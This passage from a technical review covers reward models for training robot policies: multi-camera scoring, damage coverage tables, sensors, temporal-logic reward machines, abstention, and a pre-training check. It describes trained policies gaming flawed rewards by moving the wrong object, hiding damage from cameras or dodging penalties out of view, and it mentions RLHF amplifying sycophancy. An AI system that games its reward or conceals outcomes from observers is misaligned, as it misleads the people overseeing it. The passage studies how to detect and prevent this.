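Most of the gain seems to come from reading the views together rather than from using the camera positions. On the cube-picking task, a version without the lines of sight but with the same attention rules had an error of 0.0371, close to the full model's 0.0335. A designer who can't calibrate the cameras may still get most of the benefit. The lines of sight mattered more with a single camera, where they reduced the error on the cube-picking task by 14 to 27%.

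The improvement was smaller on a real robot arm with one fixed camera and one on the wrist. Over three tasks with cups, the average error fell about 21%, from 0.103 with averaging to 0.081 with joint reading. The fixed camera alone had an error of 0.104, so averaging again added almost nothing. The test recordings were all successful demonstrations with no real failures, though the group played some backwards, froze them or briefly rewound them to imitate stalls and setbacks. Each simulated and real result comes from a single training run, and the group has not yet trained a policy on the model's scores.

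### Several cameras on real failures

RRM-Bench-1K, which supplied the paired views of the same execution, does contain real failures, and Liang and colleagues also scored its recordings using several cameras together. On the videos with three cameras, this raised the Macro-F1 of the four versions of Robo-Dopamine by 0.072 to 0.101. Macro-F1 gives rises and falls in progress equal weight. SOLE-R1, which takes one outside view and one wrist view, improved by 0.048. All five models did better with a reduced main view plus the extra cameras (two for Robo-Dopamine, one for SOLE-R1) than with a sufficient view alone, so the extra cameras made up for what the main one missed.

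Part of Robo-Dopamine's gain may come from how the single-camera test was run. The model has three image slots, and the test put the same picture in all of them. That input is unusual for a model built to compare different cameras, so it may have lowered the single-camera score.

Extra views did not improve Flora-Rewarder, which receives all the views tiled into one picture. Its score on the three-camera videos fell by 0.010, within the margin of error. Across all the videos, the extra views lowered its score by 0.034 when the main view was already sufficient. Tiling may leave too little detail in each view, but the study did not test that explanation.

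General VLMs gave mixed results on a smaller set of 205 recordings with three synchronised cameras. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared two moments at a time, reading the views jointly raised its Macro-F1 from 0.635 to 0.727, which was 0.048 higher than a majority vote over the three separate views. The gain was almost as large when every view was already sufficient, so the extra cameras did more than reveal hidden facts. But when the VLMs scored a whole sequence at once, the majority vote beat joint reading for all four VLMs compared. A vote ignores how confident the judgement from each view is, and it would let two cameras aimed at the sink overrule one that shows a broken glass, but it is a worthwhile baseline for judging progress on the task.

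The choice of main camera also matters. On 18 recordings, Liang and colleagues swapped only the camera in the first slot. All seven models they tested this way changed their judgments more often than when they received the identical input twice, with the share of unchanged judgments lower by 0.10 to 0.49. A designer should therefore test the exact camera order that the robot will use in training.

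Many errors remain even with several cameras. For the smaller version of Robo-Dopamine 2.0, extra cameras raised the share of predicted falls that were real from 16% to 22%, and the share of real falls it detected from 52% to 57%.

### A coverage check for damage

All of these results concern progress on the named task, and the cameras were set up to show that progress. The six cameras in RMTL all point at roughly the same spot on the table. The labels in RRM-Bench-1K record whether the robot did what the instruction asked. None of the studies tests whether another camera would catch a glass breaking at the far end of the counter. A model trained only to predict progress might even learn to ignore such a camera, since that view would rarely help it predict whether the mug is in the sink.

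For damage, the designer can start with a list of places. It should include everywhere the arm can reach, with its elbow and whatever it is carrying, and everywhere an object could fall, roll or spill. For each place, the designer writes down what could go wrong and which camera would show it. Here is such a list for the robot that puts a mug in the sink, with one camera on the counter and another across the room:

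| Place | Possible harm | Camera that would show it | What could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the sink | The mug lands on a plate and breaks it | Both | The robot's hand and the rim of the sink |
| Counter beside the sink | The elbow knocks over a vase | Both | The arm, as it lifts the mug |
| Counter behind the first camera | A glass falls over | Second camera | A person or the arm in between |
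| Floor below the counter | Shards or spilled water | None | Not applicable |
| Gap behind the fridge | A spoon falls in | None | Not applicable |

The designer should check each entry with an object rather than a floor plan. The designer can place a plastic cup there, first upright and then on its side, and see whether a person can tell the difference in the images the model receives. These images are often much smaller than the original video, so the camera across the room may cover the whole counter without showing whether the glass is cracked or even upright.

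A place covered by two cameras may still be out of view at times. If the arm blocks each camera in 30% of frames, it could block both at once in anywhere from 0% to 30% of frames. Because one arm may block both cameras at the same moment, the overlap may differ from the 9% expected if the blockages were independent. The designer can count the frames where both are blocked in recorded executions, before and after training.

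For each "none" in the table, the designer has to decide what to do, for example add a camera that covers the floor, close the gap behind the fridge, move fragile things out of reach, or restrict where the arm may go. The designer needs another sensor to check for harm that no camera can show, such as a hob left hot. Where the table lists a camera, the designer still has to run the paired test from that camera's view.

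## Adding other sensors and written constraints

A thermometer aimed at the hob can report heat that no camera shows. Other hidden facts need other instruments, and each reading leaves something open:

| Fact | Sensor | What the reading leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A hob ring is still hot | Infrared thermometer aimed at the ring | Whether the robot or somebody else turned it on |
| A closed kettle holds half a litre of water | Force sensor in the wrist, which reads about 4.9 newtons more than with the kettle empty | Whether the liquid is water |
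| The robot pressed too hard | Force sensor in the wrist | What it pressed against, and whether anything broke |
| A mug has an internal crack | Microphone, while the robot taps the mug | Small cracks that barely change the sound |

A program can use the temperature reading directly, without the VLM. It can record the ring's temperature before and after the execution and deduct 0.5 from the reward if the ring started cool and ended above 50°C. A misread image cannot affect that deduction, but the thermometer covers only one ring. A wrist force sensor covers every contact the robot makes with its hand, but not contact with its elbow.

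Most robots also record the positions and speeds of their own joints, so a designer can use those readings at no extra cost.

### What a robot's own readings reveal

Robots often use their own readings to check whether they have succeeded, and this check can pass when the task has failed. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (June 2026), Bedi measured how many of these false successes a detector can find from joint readings and how many from images.

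The study used two simulated tasks in which a scripted controller moved a two-armed robot: passing a cube from one arm to the other and inserting a peg into a socket. To cause real failures, Bedi moved and turned the objects slightly at the start (by up to 1.5 cm and 15° for the cube) and varied their friction. Bedi determined the true outcome from the simulator's record of where each object ended up. Bedi kept 500 executions of each task that had passed the robot's check. Of these, 47.6% of the transfers and 31.8% of the insertions were false successes. These rates depend on how much Bedi disturbed the objects and how loose the check was, so they aren't estimates of how often an ordinary robot wrongly reports success.

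One detector received 39 statistics about joint speeds, such as each joint's peak speed. The other received three numbers from the final image: the object's horizontal position, its vertical position and its area in pixels. Both were standard classifiers, tested on 150 executions per task that were not in their training data.

| Task | Detector | False successes caught | Real successes accepted |
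|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Joint readings | 97% | 97% |
| Transfer | Final image | 99% | 99% |
| Insertion | Joint readings | 65% | 81% |
| Insertion | Final image | 94% | 99% |

The insertion percentages are based on 48 false and 102 real successes. The joint detector missed 17 false successes and rejected 19 real ones, while the image detector missed three and rejected one. Bedi also built a detector with force readings but left its figures out because it did not differ measurably from the joint detector. In both tasks, most failures left an object in the wrong place, which a camera can show, so the result is weak evidence about whether force readings would help with a cracked mug or a strained hinge.

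Bedi attributes the high transfer figure to the load on the arm, which changes when a transfer fails, and considers these failures ordinary ones that a loose check missed. In the insertion task, the controller steers towards the peg's true position, so moving the peg changes the arm's path, which then gives some indication of the outcome. The path might not give this indication with a learned policy.

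The simulator also had no sensor noise, so Bedi treats the joint results as an optimistic upper bound. In the first 100 steps of the transfer task, one summary of the joint readings averaged 0.8598 for real successes and 0.8608 for false ones. That gap is about as large as the spread within each group, so a classifier can use it. If a real sensor added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the summary, the gap would be only about a tenth of the spread. In the next 100 steps, the averages were 0.2002 and 0.1929, and with the same noise the gap would be about 0.6 times the spread, so some of the signal might survive on a real robot.

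The image results are also specific to this set-up, because the detector was not a VLM and finding a brightly coloured peg in a clean simulated picture is much easier than judging a kitchen scene. With two tasks and a single random seed, the study supports the modest conclusion that joint readings can miss a misplaced object that a camera shows, and so should supplement the view of the object, not replace it.

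### Writing a rule as a condition over time

A sensor reading becomes a penalty only when somebody writes a rule for it. Take two rules for a robot that is putting a spoon away: "never touch the glass" and "close the drawer after the spoon is inside". The designer first names the events that the rules mention. Let $g$ mean that the robot touches the glass, $s$ that the spoon goes into the drawer, and $c$ that the drawer closes. In temporal logic, the two rules together are

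$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg g\;\wedge\;\mathbf{F}\,(s\wedge\mathbf{F}\,c)$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step", $\neg$ means "not", $\wedge$ means "and", and $\mathbf{F}$ means "now or at some later step". Writing the formula forces a decision that the English leaves open. This version lets the robot close the empty drawer first, provided that it closes the drawer again once the spoon is inside.

Software can translate many such formulas into a reward machine, the compact memory that allowed a reward to depend on which cloth the robot had used. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define how it runs. At each step, a labelling function reports the set of events $\sigma_t$ that are true. The machine then moves from its state $u_t$ to the next state and pays a reward:

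$$u_{t+1}=\delta_u(u_t,\sigma_t),\qquad r_t=\delta_r(u_t,\sigma_t)$$

The machine for the spoon has four states:

- **Waiting:** the spoon is not in the drawer yet. If $s$ occurs, the machine moves to "spoon in".
- **Spoon in:** if $c$ occurs, the machine moves to "done" and pays 1.
- **Done:** the execution ends as a success.
- **Failed:** the machine moves here from "waiting" or "spoon in" as soon as $g$ occurs, pays −1 and ends the execution.

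In every other case, it stays where it is and gives no reward. The table shows the results of running it on two recordings. The table includes all of the second recording, even the steps after training would stop.

| Step | Compliant execution | Machine | Violating execution | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The arm reaches for the spoon | Waiting | The arm reaches for the spoon | Waiting |
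| 2 | The spoon goes in | Spoon in | The hand bumps the glass | Failed, −1 |
| 3 | The arm withdraws | Spoon in | The spoon goes in | Failed |
| 4 | The drawer closes | Done, +1 | The drawer closes | Failed |

The machine separates the two recordings by 2 points, even if the glass settles back in place and both end with the same picture.

The size of the penalty matters. In an example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, a robot must deliver coffee in an office without stepping on the decorations. Stepping on one ends the episode with no reward, so a robot that would probably have failed anyway loses almost no expected reward. A penalty of −1 gives even an unskilled robot a reason to avoid the decorations.

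This small machine still misses two cases. It stays in "spoon in" if the robot takes the spoon out again, so it needs a transition back to "waiting". It also doesn't cover anything after the drawer closes, when the robot could hit the glass while moving its arm away. The designer can fix that by withholding the reward until the arm is at rest.

### Reporting the events

The reward machine depends on its labelling function, which in a kitchen is a VLM or a sensor. An execution that violates the constraint earns full reward if the labelling function misses the contact with the glass, and a careful execution earns nothing if it misses the spoon. A force sensor can detect contact, but it can't distinguish the glass from the drawer handle.

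Rare events cause many false alarms. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give an example with a coffee machine in two of 108 grid squares. The detector reports 99% of real visits and stays silent on 99% of other squares. When it fires, the probability that the agent has really reached a coffee machine is

$$\frac{0.99\times\frac{2}{108}}{0.99\times\frac{2}{108}+0.01\times\frac{106}{108}}\approx0.65$$

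If the robot touches the glass in one frame out of 1,000, only 9% of the same detector's alarms are correct. False alarms affect "never" rules most, because a single one makes the whole execution count as a violation. With one check per second and independent errors, the detector would wrongly fail $1-0.99^{60}\approx45\%$ of clean one-minute executions.

Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce this to under 1% if the errors were independent. They usually aren't, since a reflection that looks like contact in one frame probably looks like contact in the next. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows what can go wrong when a program ignores this correlation. In one of its tasks, a cleaning robot starts in the hall and can't see which kitchen chores are already done. An earlier version of the work, *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions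 for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), calculates the error when each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done at the start. If a program treats every step in the hall as new evidence, its estimate of the chance that the dishes were clean at some point is $1-(2/3)^t$ after $t$ steps, or 87% after five, although the correct figure is still one in three. In the 2024 experiments, the robot often stayed in the hall while estimating that the chores were probably done.

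A model that predicts the machine's state directly from the whole history worked best. Policies using it did about as well as those given the true events. However, the group trained this model on 2,000 correctly labelled executions for each task, so every new rule needs new labels. A pretrained model takes less work, and on a driving task, GPT-4o labelled events from images almost as well as a model trained for that task.

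Even with perfect labels, a machine enforces only the rules that somebody wrote. The spoon machine still gives a reward of 1 if the robot breaks a vase on its way to the drawer. Parac and colleagues partly get round this by learning the machine from executions marked as successful, failed beyond recovery or unfinished. Policies trained with the learned machines did about as well as those trained with hand-written ones. But somebody still has to mark the broken vase as a failure. The learned machine can also only use events on a fixed list, so the method cannot learn a rule about the vase if no event on the list involves it. The formal penalties for side effects require a model of the room instead of such a list.

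### When the reward should abstain

Sometimes neither the cameras nor the sensors show whether the robot kept a rule. A single score is then misleading whether it is high or low. For each requirement, a reward model should answer "met", "not met" or "cannot tell", and give a score only for the first two. None of the interfaces that Liang and colleagues tested offered a "cannot tell" option.

Since some part of the kitchen is always out of view, the model should abstain only on requirements it can normally check by sight. For example, it should abstain if the glass is visible in the first frame but the arm covers it at the end.

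Training still needs a reward value for these executions. Suppose an execution that visibly keeps the rule earns 1, one that visibly breaks it earns 0, and an abstention earns $a$. Suppose also that a person inspects a share $q$ of the abstentions and corrects their rewards to 1 or 0. On average, a robot that hides a broken glass then receives $(1-q)a$ more than the correct reward, and a careful robot whose view happened to be blocked receives $(1-q)(1-a)$ less.

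If abstaining carries no penalty, $a$ is 1, and without inspections a hidden breakage earns full reward. Setting $a$ to 0 removes the gain from hiding, but the careful robot then loses its whole reward when its arm blocks the camera and may waste time showing its work. Inspections reduce both the reward for hidden breakage and the careful robot's loss. With $a=0.5$ and $q=0.8$, each is 0.1.

A robot can gain by working fast and hiding the result, even when an abstention earns less than a visible success. Consider again a careful execution of 100 steps and a rough one of 50, with the reward at the end and $\gamma=0.99$. The hidden rough execution has the higher return if $0.99^{50}(1-q)a>0.99^{100}$, that is, if $(1-q)a$ is above about 0.61. With $a=1$, the designer has to inspect about 40% of abstentions to give careful work the higher return. With $a=0.5$, careful work has the higher return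 even without inspections, but a robot that has already broken the glass still gains by covering it.

Discarding the abstentions still amounts to assigning them a reward. Many learning algorithms make an execution more likely if its reward is above the current average and less likely if it is below. A discarded execution changes nothing, just as if it had received the average reward. Early in training, when most executions are poor, that is a better result than a visible failure.

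Li and colleagues describe a simulated car that must not run a red light but has only a forward-facing camera, so it can't see the light when it reverses through the junction. If the light is usually green, a program that picks the most likely answer records that the car broke no rule, which gives the car an incentive to reverse through without waiting. In the 2024 experiments, policies using such a program often did this. The policies learned from the true reward, which included a delayed penalty for running the light, and the program only gave them wrong information about whether they had run it. If the program had also calculated the reward, reversing would have avoided the penalty altogether.

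When the model abstains, the robot can also look for better evidence, which takes less effort than sending a person. It could move its arm out of the way or open the drawer again before the model gives its score.

### ProgressLM's unanswerable response

The closest existing interface to this is *ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a small VLM trained to estimate progress. It takes a demonstration, given as images or written steps, and one picture of the current state. It returns a percentage, or "n/a" if it can't match the picture to the demonstration.

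To create unanswerable cases, the group edited images to contradict the demonstration by recolouring, replacing, hiding or removing the key object. People kept only the convincing edits, 23.5% of the total. For written demonstrations, a model changed the object named in the steps. In one case, the demonstration is of stacking a blue block on a pink one, but the robot in the picture is holding a white block.

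Most of the 14 VLMs tested still gave a percentage in such cases, while ProgressLM was among the best at refusing. But its "n/a" means that the picture doesn't fit the demonstration, and a picture can fit without showing the decisive fact. A closed drawer looks like the end of a successful demonstration whether or not the bottle opener is inside. Following its instructions, the model should find the matching step and report nearly 100%. Liang and colleagues also distinguish a mismatch from a missing view.

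ProgressLM also wrongly returned "n/a" for 7.9% of the answerable cases overall. With image demonstrations, the rate was 0.1% when the picture came from the same camera position as the demonstration and 11.7% when it came from a different one. A second camera added to reveal the glass could therefore cause more refusals. Detection of unanswerable cases is a poor measure on its own, because a model can do well on it and still refuse too often. One InternVL model recognised unanswerable cases relatively well but also refused 38% of the answerable ones. Asking a model to reason first isn't a reliable fix. It helped most models spot unanswerable cases, but it raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B's wrong refusals from 0% to 29% with written demonstrations.

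The interface also gives one answer for the whole image. A reward for the kitchen needs to record separately that the spoon is in the drawer and that it is unknown whether the glass is intact.

### Cost, coverage and false alarms

| Remedy | Cost | What it covers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint readings | Almost none, since most robots record them | Faults that change how the arm moves or what it carries | 19 of 102 good insertions in a simulation without sensor noise |
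| Force, heat or weight sensor | Equipment and calibration for each quantity | That quantity, where the sensor can measure it | Depends on the threshold; a firm but harmless push may exceed it |
| Written rule | A short program and a detector for each event | The rules that somebody wrote | 45% of clean one-minute executions, if each one-second check has a 1% error rate |
| Abstention | Examples with labelled views, and inspections | Requirements that normally have a decisive view | ProgressLM refused 7.9% of answerable cases |

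The false-alarm figures come from different tasks, so we can't use them to rank the remedies. Abstention shows the designer where evidence is missing, but doesn't supply it. For a few known dangers, such as the hob, a dedicated sensor with a simple threshold is the easiest remedy to trust. A written rule works well for requiring steps in a certain order or banning an action, as long as the robot can reliably detect the events involved.

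As with extra cameras, combining several checks catches more problems but also raises more false alarms. A designer can apply automatic penalties only when a reliable check fails, and have the robot look more closely when a less reliable one does. For example, after an unusual joint reading during a peg insertion, the robot could move its hand away and take another picture. A false alarm would then delay the robot by a few seconds, and it would not lose the reward.

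## Checking the reward before and during training

Suppose a robot opens the correct drawer in 4% of its attempts, the wrong one in 1% and neither in the rest. A reward model gives full reward for opening either drawer and none otherwise. If a designer tests the model on pairs of one success and one failure, it ranks 99.5% of the pairs correctly, counting ties as half, because only one in 96 failures involves the wrong drawer.

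Training then replaces the executions that received no reward with the two kinds that received full reward. If both kinds grow at the same rate, the policy ends up opening the right drawer 80% of the time and the wrong one 20% of the time. Opening the wrong drawer, the one failure the reward model misses, is now twenty times as common. It is also the only failure left, so the same model ranks only 50% of the new pairs correctly.

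### Early results

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues at Google DeepMind saw no sign of such a problem in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (December 2023). They trained agents to find, lift and move objects in a simulated house and to open apps on a simulated phone. CLIP compared each picture with descriptions of the goal and of other goals. The agent earned 1 if the right description fitted well enough relative to the others, and 0 otherwise. The agents started from random behaviour and never received the true reward, which the team logged separately. Both rewards rose together, with a steady gap between them, and the true reward did not fall before training ended.

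That result is only partly reassuring. A longer run might have ended differently, and a particular fault can become more common even as the true reward rises. The comparison with other goals may also have helped, since an image of the agent holding the wrong object could match another goal's description better.

Results on real robots looked promising too. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained a robot arm on two tasks it had not practised, using a different source of reward each time. They then measured success over 20 trials per task:

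| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

In a separate simulation, they found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on recorded executions and the success of policies trained with it. They concluded that accuracy on recordings is a good guide to how well training will go. This is fair for success, but a success rate doesn't show what the robot did when it failed or what else it moved.

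Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, did find a problem when they trained a simulated robot to fit a nut onto a peg, using a general VLM's yes-or-no judgement of success as the reward. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The VLM often reported success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut. The group improved the reward by having a second VLM rewrite the instruction until the first reported fewer false successes on a handful of demonstrations. Their examples of an unfinished task were the earlier parts of successful demonstrations, so they included no case that would lead the second VLM to rule out the wrong object in the instruction.

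In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026; not the team behind RRM-Bench-1K) trained a real robot to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a table. The robot's success rate rose from 20% to 85% with rewards from their own model, Robometer, and to 55% with rewards from RoboReward. During training, RoboReward labelled 51 attempts as successes, but 45 of them were failures, often because the robot had handled another object. Robometer labelled 18 attempts as successes, all correctly.

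### Success and wrong-object failures rise together

Robometer had the same weakness on another task. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), a separate group from the SafeStage and MVR teams, trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They count an execution as a success if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 mm open. In a wrong-object failure, the robot performs the instructed action on an object the instruction did not name. For this task, that means the robot fails to open the middle drawer far enough and opens the upper drawer more than 20 mm further.

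Robometer received eight frames of each execution, and its estimated probability of success was the reward. Each training run used 5,040 executions. For comparison, the group trained the same starting policy on the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. They judged all the policies from the simulator's record of the drawers, which the reward models never received. The table shows the change in percentage points from the starting policy, which had 17.2% successes and 14.1% wrong-object failures.

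| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures | All executions that opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

The Robometer and completion rows each average five runs, and the other two rows each average three. With Robometer, success and wrong-object failures both rose in all five runs, and the 95% interval for each change is about ±3.5 points.

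The last column matters because a wrong-object failure is counted only when the task fails, so a robot that opens both drawers counts as a success. Over eight runs with Robometer, about half of the extra successes also involved opening the upper drawer, compared with about a quarter with the completion signal.

The published recipe penalizes the robot for every step, offsets part of that penalty for predicted progress, and ends the execution once Robometer's confidence in success exceeds 60%. In a separate set of drawer executions, 89% of wrong-object failures crossed that threshold, compared with only 73% of real successes. The wrong-object failures also crossed it earlier on average, so the robot was penalized less for them.

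The group then ran the policies on a real robot and a matching cabinet without further training. Each row covers 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained policies differ by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The size of the effect on a real robot is therefore uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear.

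### Why accuracy looked good

Someone who tested Robometer before training would have found little wrong. On the starting policy's executions, a random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time. Against wrong-object failures alone, the figure was 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure is an average weighted by how common each kind of failure is. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were others, so

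$$\frac{72}{424}\times0.539+\frac{352}{424}\times0.914\approx0.85$$

Most failures were easy to recognise because the robot had achieved very little. Detecting these failures better would raise the overall figure without improving Robometer's ability to distinguish one drawer from another.

When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to "open the top drawer", Robometer still scored executions that opened the middle drawer higher. When they changed it to "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero. The scores therefore reflected whether the task was to open a drawer, but not which drawer the instruction named. The drawers were in view, so the error came from misinterpretation rather than missing evidence.

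### Which outcomes training makes more common

A simple model of training explains these results. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[R(\tau)]-\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much the two policies' executions differ. The tilt strength $\eta$ sets how hard training pushes for reward. The best solution multiplies the probability of each execution by $e^{\eta R(\tau)}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If a share $p_0(c)$ of executions had outcome $c$ before training, the new share is

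$$p_\eta(c)=p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\eta R}\mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\eta R}]}$$

When $\eta$ is small, $e^{\eta R}$ is close to $1+\eta R$, which gives

$$p_\eta(c)\approx p_0(c)\,\big[1+\eta\,(\bar R_c-\bar R)\big]$$

where $\bar R_c$ is the average reward for that outcome and $\bar R$ is the average over all executions. Under weak optimisation, an outcome therefore becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average. A failure doesn't have to outscore success.

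Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, had derived the same condition for language models that learn to agree with a user's false beliefs. They also showed that picking the best of several answers favours whatever is common among the highest-scoring ones. A designer who picks among finished executions can therefore have the same problem, but can only choose from what the policy already does.

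In the drawer experiment, successes made up 17.2% of the starting executions and scored 0.64 on average. Wrong-object failures made up 14.1% and scored 0.61. The overall average was 0.32, so the remaining 68.7% must have averaged about 0.18. If every execution with a given outcome gets that outcome's average score, a tilt strength of 2 changes the shares as follows:

| Outcome | Share before | Score | Weight $e^{2R}$ | Share × weight | Share after |
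|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.172 | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.62 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 0.141 | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Other failure | 0.687 | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.99 | 47% |

Actual training ended at about 27% and 25%. The match comes partly from choosing a suitable tilt strength. Luo and colleagues made a stricter comparison by reweighting all 512 starting executions and setting the tilt from the rise in reward that training achieved. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. In eight training runs, they rose by 10.0 and 10.2 points. The formula can't account for new behaviour that training creates, because it can only change how often the policy does things it already did.

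Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the averages. In a simpler version of the drawer task, the group restricted training to selecting from 24 fixed sequences of random noise that steer the policy. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 while successes fell from 12 to 4. A designer watching the success rate would notice this drop, but not the earlier stage in which successes and wrong-object failures both increase.

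### What a failure competes with

Sometimes a behavior's average reward should be compared with that of the behavior it replaces, rather than with the overall average. In another task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a nearly identical cube beside it as a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it did so instead of stacking the target. Training should therefore make wrong-object stacks more common only if they score higher on average than correct ones.

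Robometer tended to give higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. With the decoy in that position, wrong-object stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55. The group predicted before training that wrong-object stacks would become more common, and they rose from 20% to 69%. Training on the simulator's success signal eliminated them. When the group swapped the cubes, they predicted no increase, and wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to 0%.

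In the swapped version, comparing wrong-object stacks with all executions would have given a false alarm. They scored 0.52, above the overall average of 0.34 but below the 0.73 for correct stacks. The designer therefore has to know which behaviours the policy substitutes for one another. Here, swapping the cubes was enough to show this, because the robot still reached for the same place.

### Four steps before training

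Luo and colleagues turn the rule into a check:

1. Run the starting policy once on the scenes chosen for evaluation.
2. Sort the executions into successes, wrong-object failures and all other failures.
3. Use the reward under consideration to score them all.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the executions they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

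This check takes 120 to 512 executions, compared with 5,040 for one training run. If there is no simulator, a person can label the videos. In the real robot's 120 starting trials, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all trials, so the check would have detected the problem there too.

The check's prediction was correct in all nine of the group's main studies, and in seven of them it came before training. That is good evidence, but the nine studies cover only two tasks. The check also works only if the failure occurs at least a few times in the starting executions. If it never occurs in 512 executions, its true rate could still be about 0.6%, and a policy may learn it later. Repeating the check on executions from partly trained policies would help.

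### Putting the other objects back

When the check predicts problems, the reward has to change. Subtracting the score that the same video gets with an instruction naming the other drawer made the ranking worse, because Robometer ignored which drawer the instruction named. Training a separate success detector on labelled outcomes worked, but for the drawer task it used labels from 384 executions.

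The group's other repair needs a simulator but no labels. After each execution, a program goes back to the eight moments the reward uses, returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and renders the pictures again. Robometer then scores the new pictures. If the robot opened the upper drawer and the instruction didn't name it, the new pictures show the arm and an upper drawer that hasn't moved.

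On the drawer task, the average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. The average score of successes hardly changed, at 0.61. Training on this re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training on the completion signal. In the stacking arrangement where wrong-object stacks had risen to 69%, it eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%. The repair carried over to the real robot, with 18.3% successes and 10.8% wrong-object failures. As a control, the group re-rendered the pictures without moving anything back, and wrong-object failures still increased.

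The repair stops the robot from earning credit for moving the wrong object, but it also removes that movement from the pictures being scored, even though the camera recorded it. Suppose one robot opens the middle drawer and another opens it but also knocks over a vase. The re-rendered pictures show the vase standing in both cases. If nothing else differs, both robots get the same score, even if Robometer would have penalised the fallen vase in the original pictures.

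The drawer results are consistent with this. Neither reward discourages opening the upper drawer, and the share of executions that opened it rose by 4.7 points under the re-rendered reward, compared with 5.0 under the completion signal.

Some tasks also require moving things the instruction doesn't name. If a robot has to make an omelette, for example, the program would restore the eggs to their unbroken state. The designer needs to list such objects as part of the task.

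The group tried giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, and success fell from 88 to 25 out of 512 executions. Of the 88 original successes, 85 had nudged another drawer by more than that, so the rule removed the reward from almost every example of the behaviour it was meant to encourage. Wrong-object failures also fell, from 72 to 29, but mostly because the robot now accomplished little. A looser limit might work better, but the group didn't test one.

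A more promising approach is to score the task from the re-rendered pictures and deduct points for damage using a separate measure. The simulator already records where the vase was before the reset, so the program can calculate the deduction from that record.

### Extending the check to rough handling and hidden damage

The same arithmetic should apply to other faults, although nobody has yet tested the check on them. Suppose 20% of a starting policy's executions are careful successes, 10% are rough successes and 70% are failures. The reward does not distinguish rough from careful, so both kinds of success score 0.9, while failures score 0.2. With a tilt strength of 2, careful successes rise to about 42% of executions and rough ones to about 21%. A third of successes are still rough, but rough successes are now about twice as frequent.

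If a fault doesn't show in the video, successes with the fault score about the same as other successes. Any useful reward scores successes above the overall average, so the four-step check will nearly always predict that such a fault becomes more common. Successes with the fault have to score below other successes for the fault to become a smaller share of successes, and below the average of all executions for it to become less common overall. The designer should therefore make both comparisons, using discounted totals as in the same-end-state test.

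The second comparison also gives the minimum size of the penalty. In the example, the overall average is 0.41, and deducting $d$ from rough successes lowers it by $0.1d$. Rough successes fall below the average if $0.9-d<0.41-0.1d$, so $d$ has to be more than about 0.54. If a sensor detects only 60% of rough successes, $d$ has to be more than about 0.91.

For this, every execution needs a label for the fault as well as for success. The four outcome classes that Peng and colleagues use would be a good starting point. The labels have to come from something other than the reward's own pictures:

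| Fault | Label needed for each execution | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Rough handling | Whether the force exceeded a limit for that object | Simulated contact forces or a wrist sensor |
| Disturbed surroundings | Which objects moved, and how far | Simulated positions or photographs of the whole room |
| Hidden damage | The condition of each object afterwards | A simulated damage model or inspection by hand |
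| Wrong order | The time of each step | A simulator log or a person watching the video |

Several recent benchmarks could supply the simulated labels. *ManiPhysicsBench* (2026) compares the contact forces in each grasp with a physically based damage threshold. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) gives every object and the robot a health value that starts at 100. When the load from a contact exceeds an object's limit, the object loses health in proportion to the excess. If a glass has a limit of 20 and loses 2 points for each unit above it, a load of 35 removes 30 points. Heat and spilled liquid can also reduce health, but only in one of the two simulators the project supports.

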